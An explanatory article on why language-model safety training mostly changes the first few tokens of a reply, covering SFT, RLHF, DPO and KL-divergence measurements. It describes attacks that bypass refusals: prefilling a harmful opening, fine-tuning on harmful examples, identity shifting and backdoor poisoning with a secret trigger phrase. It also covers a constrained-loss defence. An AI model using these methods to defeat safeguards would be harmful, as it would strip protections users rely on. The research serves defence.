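# Why safety alignment of language models is often shallow: weak learning in the later tokens of a response

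## How a language model is trained to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Developers first train it on that task alone, over billions of words. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. The part of this training that concerns refusals is usually called safety alignment.

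Refusal training works on plain harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of two open models. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the aligned version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1%. But the training had changed the models' predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment. Someone who can make the reply start differently may therefore get a harmful answer.

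### Writing a reply one token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is usually close to a word. Words in other languages break into more tokens. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A token's position is its place in the reply, counted from the first token.

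Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and they can be any real number, positive or negative. A function named the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

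Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. No token gets a probability of exactly zero, however low its logit, so even a well-aligned model gives some probability to the first word of a harmful answer.

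The software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. Users of many systems can adjust the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, while a high temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens are picked more often. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. With "all" added, the next prediction gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This continues until the network produces a marker for the end of the reply. The procedure never revises earlier tokens, and each prediction depends on the text so far, whether the model or someone else wrote it.

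### The loss at each position

Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for a reply of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for everything in the reply before it. Write $\theta$ for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which large models have billions. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on what came before:

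$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a refusal begins "I cannot help", and a model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn. The probability of the phrase is their product, 0.045.

Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss. For text that the model should learn to produce, the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per position:

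$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the three-token phrase, the terms are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11, using natural logarithms, and they add up to 3.10. Most of the loss comes from the first position, where the model's prediction was worst. Jurafsky and Martin divide by the number of tokens to get an average, which changes only the scale within a single reply. At every position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens from the training example instead of its own guesses. This is called teacher forcing, and it matters a good deal for refusals.

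A gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Since the loss is a sum over positions, so is the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \left[-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

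Each term on the right is a per-token gradient. A small change to the weights in the direction opposite this gradient would lower the loss at that one position, and researchers use the gradient's length to measure how much the position contributes to learning.

A model uses the same weights $\theta$ to predict every token, so an update driven mostly by position 1 also shifts the predictions at position 50, perhaps usefully and perhaps not. A small per-token gradient at position 50 means that this position contributed little to the example's update, but the predictions there may still have changed.

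### Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO

Jurafsky and Martin's latest draft divides the training of a modern model into four stages: pretraining on raw text, instruction tuning, preference alignment, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models learn to refuse mostly in the two middle stages, mainly through three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the base model's training on requests with good replies attached. For safety, the examples are harmful requests with refusals. The objective is the loss by position from above, averaged over a dataset $D$ of such pairs:

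$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The formula is not specific to safety, so the model learns to refuse from the refusals in the training data. In a 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, who took harmful questions from existing collections, used a language model to write paraphrases and safe answers, and checked the answers by hand. Adding 500 of these examples to a large general instruction set was enough to reduce the model's harmfulness substantially. Because this training uses teacher forcing, the model predicts every token of a refusal after the first with the preceding tokens of that refusal as context.

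Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a measure of how far one model's predictions have moved from another's, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Per-token KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ at a single position, when both models have read the same request and the same earlier tokens. For example, a vocabulary might have only two tokens, "I" and "Sure". If, at the start of a reply to a harmful request, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the aligned model gave 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the divergence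 would be only 0.02, and if the two models agreed exactly it would be zero. The order of the models matters, and putting the base model first in the original example gives 0.51. Qi and colleagues put the aligned model first.

The best-known description of RLHF comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned the model on written demonstrations. Then human labelers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each reply a single score $r(x,y)$ that agreed with the rankings. In the last step the language model wrote its own replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise

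$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. Averaged over the model's own replies, the second term equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from this reference, so it penalizes the model for moving away from it, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a language model that moves too far can find bad replies that score well. By the chain rule, the log ratio is a sum of one term per token, and Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty token by token, but the reward is given only once, for the finished reply.

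InstructGPT is more useful as an example of RLHF than of refusal training. Its labelers prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user might be asking for something harmful, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. To train a model to refuse with RLHF, developers need comparisons that rank the refusal above the harmful answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and without sampling replies during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best possible model gives each reply its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that everything sums to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the ratio of the two models' probabilities,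 plus a term that depends only on the request and cancels whenever one compares two replies to it. So a dataset of pairs is enough. With $y^{+}$ for the refusal, $y^{-}$ for the harmful reply, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

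Each training step raises the probability of the refusal's tokens and lowers that of the harmful reply's tokens. A single weight multiplies the whole update for a pair. It starts at 0.5, when the model and the reference are identical, and shrinks toward zero as the model separates the two replies. If the quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches 5, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect on the model. Each log-ratio is a sum over positions, so a large change at a few tokens can shrink the weight for all the others.

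Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead use the base model as the reference and start training from it, a simplification to keep in mind when reading their theoretical results.

Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his RLHF Book course that instruction tuning often teaches a model to repeat specific token sequences, while preference training and RLHF modify replies as a whole. Developers usually use more than one of these methods. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) describe several rounds of curating data, training with DPO, running safety benchmarks, and having a team attack the model to find what to fix next.

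### Two kinds of later token

The later tokens of a response can follow two kinds of context. Jurafsky and Martin use the example request "How can I embezzle money?" If an aligned model begins its reply "Embezzling is a felony, I", the request and that opening form a refusal context, which is a harmful request followed by the start of a refusal. If the reply instead begins "Start by creating fake", they form a harmful context, which is a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer. The next token is a later token in both cases, but in the refusal context the model only has to continue, while in the harmful context a safe model has to break off and change direction.

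Learning is also weak for different reasons in refusals and in harmful contexts. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has started, so the later tokens of a refusal example have little loss and can produce small per-token gradients. In harmful contexts, the main problem is a lack of training examples. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write demonstrations would find it unnatural to start a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model trains on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that the reward model could penalize.

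DPO is a partial exception, because its rejected replies place the model in harmful contexts. There, the model learns to lower the probability of the harmful token that came next, but no example shows it what to write instead unless some preferred replies begin with harmful text and then recover. A measurement at the fortieth token of a refusal therefore can't substitute for one at the fortieth token of a harmful answer.

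### Attack success rate and the test sets

Researchers mostly measure how well refusals hold up by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. Qi and colleagues use that term only for tests with an attack, and call the share without an attack the harmfulness rate.

Much of the work on shallow alignment uses HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions behind the Llama and Gemma figures above. According to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), it has 30 instructions in each of 11 prohibited categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. Each request accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the rate. Another language model usually grades the replies, but studies use different graders. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*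 (2026) uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini and counts a reply as harmful if it scores 3 or more on a five-point scale. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, it also reports results with and without the reasoning text, because harmful material can appear in the reasoning but not the answer, or the reverse.

The other common test set is AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), with 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions. Its criterion is looser because an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the behavior. A useless answer could count as a success there and still score below 3 on a five-point scale of harm, so models with the same 40% attack success rate on the two tests may not be equally unsafe.

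## Evidence that safety training changes mostly the first tokens

### The divergence curve on harmful answers

To find where safety training had changed a model, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned model with its base model position by position. They had a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions, then computed the per-token KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model along each answer.

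In this test, both models predict each next token of the same prepared text instead of writing their own replies, so a difference between their predictions at position 40 can't come from replies that diverged earlier.

A safe model should be ready to break off a harmful answer at any point, so its predictions should diverge strongly from an unaligned model's throughout the answer. But for both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence is much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues interpret this as the models using up most of the change that the RLHF penalty allows on their opening words. A few tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions are close to those of a model with no safety training, which fits the high success rates of prefilling attacks.

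### Why a refusal opening is enough

Aligned models begin their refusals with only a few phrases. On the HEx-PHI benchmark of harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such phrases alone by forcing the base models to begin their replies with one and then letting them continue freely. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

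| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Openings work better when they commit the model more firmly to refusing. "I cannot" can still continue as "I cannot recommend this, but", which is probably why extending it to "I cannot fulfill" cuts Llama's rate of harmful responses by two thirds.

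The training text of base models contains many refusals, and people who start by refusing seldom go on to comply. To measure how base models reflect this tendency, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that a base model gives to each actual next token. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rises sharply after the first positions and then levels off, in both refusals and harmful answers. They consider values of around 0.5 high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well.

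The base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can work by changing mainly the first tokens. A single very improbable token makes a whole harmful answer improbable. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero and the rest of the answer, given that token, a probability of one. This model never produces the answer by itself, so it passes any test that sends only plain harmful requests, but it has no protection from the second token onward.

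The experiment shows that a short opening could account for most of the safety of an aligned model on plain requests, but not that training took this route. The published paper claims only that current models "likely" exploit the shortcut. The June 2024 preprint by Qi and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the opening "I cannot fulfill" was sufficient to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. The published version rightly drops that sentence, since the base Llama model with this opening still gave harmful answers to 5.4% of 330 requests, or about 18, and the aligned model gave none. These counts include only replies that the GPT-4 grader gave the top score of 5, so milder failures count as safe.

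### The earlier finding on ordinary questions

Researchers had observed the convergence of aligned and base models before anyone tied it to safety. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues studied what alignment changes in general. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 varied instructions, always taking its most probable token, and checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the same context. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three.

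The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "Here" and "Remember", and words used in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However". Names, facts and figures mostly came from the base model. The KL divergence between the two models fell as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth position, the aligned model's token was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end the base model could give it a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that alignment mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant while its knowledge comes from pretraining.

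The decline may occur partly because the start of a reply is hard to predict. A reply can begin in many ways, and each further token narrows what can follow. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B and found that their predictions differ more often where the base model is uncertain.

These results make Qi and colleagues' curve harder to interpret. Llama-2-7B-Chat differs from Llama-2-7B in its general instruction training as well as its safety training, and general training alone seems to produce a divergence that falls with position. So safety training probably doesn't account for all of the early peak on harmful answers. The low divergence at later tokens is still a concern, because Qi and colleagues measured it along harmful answers, where matching the base model means continuing to comply. Matching it was harmless in Lin and colleagues'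 measurements, which followed the aligned model's own replies.

### Measurements on newer models

Later work has repeated the comparison on newer models, often with a different pair of models or a different text. *SafeCOMM* (2025) examined three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data, which can weaken refusals. On harmful telecom prompts, all three diverged strongly from their unaligned base versions over the first few tokens and then quickly converged with them. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in models without further fine-tuning, so it does not prove that the telecom fine-tuning degraded safety, although *SafeCOMM* treats it as token-level proof.

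Comparing harmful with harmless requests helps to separate the effects of safety training from changes in style. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) does this for Llama models by counting base-favored tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Over the first three positions, there were about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. From position 15 onward, there were about 35 and 25. Part of the difference between the models is therefore specific to harmful contexts, and that part shrinks at later positions but doesn't disappear. However, the base model was Llama-3.1-8B and the aligned one was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so some of the gap may come from comparing different releases.

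In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that predictions can differ most in the early tokens even without any difference in training. They compared the predictions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model, with and without a safety instruction. The comparison used 500 replies that the model had written to harmful requests without the instruction. A symmetric form of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30.

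They then took the ten tokens with the largest divergence and split each value into the average for its position and an excess due to the token itself. The excess was larger. The tokens included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", which open a compliant answer, and formatting marks such as the double asterisks for bold type. So divergence is high at the start partly because words that signal compliance tend to appear there. A safety instruction in the prompt also produces a peak at the start, so the peak alone isn't evidence of a flaw in training.

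*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* measures where in a reply a base model spreads its probability over many tokens. These uncertain positions cluster early in replies to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, but are spread more evenly in replies to the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. If alignment acts mostly where the base model is uncertain, as *Nudging* suggests, its effect should be more concentrated at the start for harmful requests than for ordinary ones.

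Some training does reach further. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a measure with a direction. For each token of an unsafe reply, they calculated how much less probable training had made it:

$$\delta(t) = \log p_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive $\delta(t)$ means that the trained model suppresses the unsafe token. Over 200 unsafe replies for models from the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Yi families, the mean of $\delta(t)$ between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the paper's own method, which orders the training pairs from easy to hard and updates the reference model between stages. In natural logarithms, 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less probable, and 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less probable.

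Even standard DPO is not shallow by this measure, which seems to conflict with the earlier curves. Differences in setup probably explain much of the gap. The starting models were finished models whose refusals had been removed, rather than pretrained base models. DPO also trains directly on unsafe replies, and the 200 test replies came from the same dataset as the training pairs. Most importantly, a model may still produce one unsafe wording after training makes another improbable. Prefilling attacks still succeeded against the standard DPO models in 34% to 60% of cases.

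Training can also move the decision to comply or refuse to a later position. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write two lines before every reply, one about the user's intent and one with the decision. Given the same instructions, each trained model diverged from the same model before this training across the positions where those two lines usually appear. The divergence peaked near the decision and then faded.

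This curve should be interpreted with care, because the text that the models followed was a direct answer from the original model and contained no decision lines. Ma and colleagues used separate replies to locate the decision. Their interventions are more convincing. When they forced the decision line to read "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies in all 104 test conversations. This reproduces the shortcut in another form, although these were already aligned chat models. When they forced the line to read "comply", the untrained models mostly lost their safety, while the trained ones kept far more of it. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision before it.

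Where to start counting tokens is also an issue for reasoning models. In *SAVeR2*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune such models on examples that assess the request in writing before refusing it. The refusal comes well into the text, so a curve that starts at the first token of the reasoning measures something different from one that starts at the first token of the answer.

### What per-token KL cannot show

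Qi and colleagues call KL divergence "a neutral measure" of how much two distributions differ. It doesn't show whether the difference makes a model safer. For example, a model that answered harmful requests in rhyme would diverge from its base model at every position without being safer. So when Qi and colleagues later trained a model to diverge more at late positions, they also had to attack it to find out whether it had become safer.

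A small divergence between an aligned model and its base model is hard to interpret without knowing the context. When the two match after "I apologize, but I cannot", there is little left to fix, but the same match ten tokens into a harmful answer is a weakness. Saying that alignment is "five tokens deep" therefore means little without specifying which text the models were continuing.

There is also no agreed threshold for how many tokens count as "a few". Lyu and colleagues define shallow alignment formally with two positions, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The aligned model closely matches the alignment data before $t_1$ and stays within a chosen tolerance of the base model after $t_2$. The definition puts no upper limit on $t_2$, so it doesn't provide a threshold.

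Averaging KL divergence by position can also hide small effects that add up. Suppose that at every position of a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off to refuse and the aligned model has a 2% chance. If their predictions are otherwise the same, the KL divergence is only about 0.04 at each position, which would look flat on most plots. Over 40 tokens, though, the aligned model would break off in about 55% of replies and the base model in about 4%. Per-token KL can therefore understate how well a model recovers. A direct test is to start the model on a harmful answer, let it continue, and measure how often it breaks off.

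KL divergence compares only the models' outputs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal states can clearly indicate harm deep into a reply, even where its next-token predictions show little of this.

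## The claim that gradients weaken with position, and what has been measured

The divergence curves show where safety training changed a model, but not why it changed the later positions so little. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that this results from how language models learn, because the gradient weakens along the reply and the later tokens get too little signal. The paper first appeared in November 2025 as *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, the preprint that introduced base-favored tokens. The AAAI version, published in March 2026, gives the same formulas.

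The right remedy depends on why later gradients are small. If position itself weakens the gradient, safety training will be shallow whatever examples it uses, and developers would have to change the loss. If the gradients are small only because the usual examples leave little to learn in later tokens, better examples could be enough.

### The proposed mechanism

Bach and colleagues write GradMag for the length of the per-token gradient:

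$$\text{GradMag}(t) = \left\| \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\|_2$$

The double bars mean squaring every entry of the per-token gradient, adding the squares and taking the square root. For a model with two weights and gradient entries of 3 and 4, GradMag would be 5.

They give two reasons why GradMag should fall as $t$ grows. First, they argue that early tokens have shorter dependency chains, while later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention computations. (Attention is the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.) Second, they argue that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that affect early positions receive gradient from many terms of the loss, whereas a later token contributes only to its own term.

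Bach and colleagues add an account of how mistakes build up. They define the influence of position $i$ on a later position $t$ as

$$\text{Influence}(i \to t) = \left\| \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial h_i} \right\|_2$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, the list of numbers that the network computes internally for that token. A large value means that a small change to the network's internal state at token $i$ would noticeably change the prediction at token $t$. They then write $\epsilon_i$ for the per-token KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model at position $i$, and define the accumulated error as

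$$\text{Error}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \epsilon_i \cdot \text{Influence}(i \to t)$$

On this account, an attacker who controls the opening of a reply creates large deviations. These add up, and the model fails to correct them at later positions because it received too little training signal there.

### Why path length does not explain it

The argument about dependency chains fits older recurrent networks better than transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, so information from token 1 passes through 49 updates before it reaches token 50, and the gradient often shrinks as it travels back through them. In a transformer, every layer lets each position read all earlier positions directly. Llama-2-7B, for example, computes its predictions at positions 1 and 50 through the same 32 layers, so the later prediction has more context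 but not a longer path through the network.

More context could still dilute the gradient in a weaker sense, because attention spreads a fixed total weight over the available tokens, so each gets less on average as the text grows. But after a request of 50 tokens, position 1 of the reply already has 50 tokens of context and position 6 has 55. That 10% increase is unlikely to cause a steep fall in the gradient over those first few positions. The per-token gradient also sums contributions from every token in the context, so a longer context adds more contributions while making them smaller on average. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the text, so it can't be determined from the formula alone.

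The argument from early influence has a different problem. All positions share the same weights, so no group of weights belongs to the early tokens. Bach and colleagues are right that the hidden state at position 1 feeds into every later prediction, and that the loss at position 50 therefore sends some gradient back through the network's processing of position 1. But that gradient counts toward GradMag(50), not GradMag(1), because it comes from the loss at position 50. If it affected GradMag at all, it would make the later values larger.

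Pretraining is also hard to reconcile with the account. Bach and colleagues attribute the weakening to the sequential structure of the loss, but base models learn from the same loss on very long texts. If that structure left later positions with too little signal, base models should predict badly far into a text. Lyu and colleagues found that base models predict the later tokens of refusals and harmful answers much better than the first ones. Part of this improvement comes from the extra context, but a model can use that context well only if it learned how in training.

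### Successful training counts as error

A more basic flaw is that the error formula gives larger errors when safety training works, because $\epsilon_i$ measures how far training has moved the model from its base version at position $i$. Suppose every influence equals 1, and compare the errors at position 10. A base model with no safety training has zero divergence everywhere, so its error is zero. A shallowly aligned model with a divergence of 2 at only the first three positions has an error of 6. A model with a divergence of 2 at all nine earlier positions, the deep change that Bach and colleagues want, has an error of 18.

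Their own results contradict the formula. They report that a repair method raises the divergence at every position they plot, which they treat as evidence of deeper alignment, but the formula implies that the repaired model accumulated far more error.

The influence term also discards direction, because it is a norm and a norm is never negative. An early change that makes a later refusal more likely therefore counts the same as one that makes it less likely. Bach and colleagues also don't specify which layer's hidden state they mean, although the numbers can differ between layers. To describe how a bad opening damages the rest of a reply, the formula would need a measure of harm in place of $\epsilon_i$ and some record of direction.

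These objections would matter less if data showed the predicted decline, but neither version of the paper plots GradMag or reports values for it, influence, or error. The figures in the published version show per-token KL divergence, counts of base-favored tokens, the most frequent of those tokens, the effect of the repair method on divergence, and attack success rates. The preprint adds a figure on token frequencies. All of these describe the models after training. Weak gradients would produce a small divergence at position 15, but so would training data with no harmful contexts. The gradient account is therefore a hypothesis that Bach and colleagues have stated but not tested.

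### Gradient norms during a fine-tuning attack

Qi and colleagues had already plotted, by position, the quantity that Bach and colleagues call GradMag, in an experiment that removes safety instead of teaching it. This was a fine-tuning attack, in which someone who can train an aligned model further, for example through a provider's customization service, uses a small set of harmful examples to undo its refusals.

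Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per training step. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 1.5% of the 330 HEx-PHI requests harmfully. The rate rose to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. By then, the model had seen each harmful pair about four times at most.

During this training they recorded the average loss and the average gradient norm at each position of the harmful answers. Both were much larger over the first few tokens. They also had the fine-tuned models reply to the HEx-PHI requests and measured how far each model's predictions had moved from those of the original aligned model. The predictions had moved most at the early positions.

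Qi and colleagues attribute the large early gradients in these plots to the large early loss, rather than to position itself. Safety training had taught the model to open with a refusal, so it gave the first token of a harmful answer a very low probability. For example, a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9 at position 1, while a later token of the same answer with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.7. Because of the softmax, a badly predicted token produces a large gradient, so the gradient is concentrated where the model's prediction is furthest from the training text.

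Qi and colleagues' measurements on harmless data suggest that position is not the cause of the large gradients at the first tokens. If it were, those gradients would be large even when the model already predicted the tokens well. They fine-tuned the same model on two ordinary tasks, writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and summarizing conversations (Samsum), and again found much larger gradients at the first few tokens. They attribute this to instruction training, which had made the model confident that a helpful reply starts with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The examples in both datasets go straight to the answer, so the model's first prediction was wrong.

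Neither experiment fully separates the two explanations. In all three datasets, the early tokens were also the ones the model predicted badly, so loss varied with position. In the harmful examples, the model's early predictions were so far off because of earlier safety training, so it would be circular to use the large gradients there to explain why safety training is shallow.

Training on the harmless datasets also damaged safety. After ten steps, the rate of harmful answers was 13.6% with the database task and 22.1% with the summaries. After the full training of more than 600 steps, it was 14.9% and 25.5%, so most of the damage came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large updates to the opening tokens of ordinary replies also affected the opening tokens of refusals.

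### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues then intervened directly. If fine-tuning attacks work by changing the opening tokens, limiting that change should preserve safety. They replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with a constrained one:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

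Here $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The effect is easier to see in the gradient. At each position it equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \left[\log p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]\right)$$

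If fine-tuning has made a token $r$ times as probable as it was in the original model, this weight is $2/(1 + r^{\beta_t})$. At the start, $r$ and the weight are both 1, so the constrained loss begins exactly like ordinary fine-tuning. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the weight is 0.89 for $\beta_t = 0.1$, 0.48 for $\beta_t = 0.5$ and 0.02 for $\beta_t = 2$, at which point the token contributes almost nothing to the update. DPO has a similar weight that shrinks as training succeeds, but it applies to a whole pair of replies rather than to each position separately.

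Qi and colleagues prove that as $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the loss at that position becomes the ordinary loss plus a constant. They also prove that as $\beta_t$ grows very large, only tokens that have become less probable than in the original model add to the loss. Because probabilities sum to one, a model cannot make some tokens more probable without making others less probable. So if every token can occur in the training data, the loss at that position in this limit is lowest only when the model's predictions match the original model's.

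They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 at the first position, to 2 at positions 2 to 5, and to 0.1 everywhere after that. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples, now for 25 passes over the data, gave attack success rates of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. For Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%.

They also tested two other attacks. In identity shifting, the training examples teach the model to describe itself as wholly obedient and to open every answer affirmatively. In backdoor poisoning, the examples teach it to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. The constrained runs had a second protection, a warmup that gradually increased the step size over the first ten training steps. The table separates the effects of the two protections for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with attack success rates in percent.

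| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warmup | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with secret phrase | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Math problems | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

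Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the constrained loss. This holds for harmful examples and backdoors, but for the summaries, warmup alone produced nearly all the improvement and the constraint alone almost none. Identity shifting needed both. It makes sense that warmup matters, given the formula, because the weight starts at 1 whatever the value of $\beta_t$, and a few full-sized steps are enough to undo the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect.

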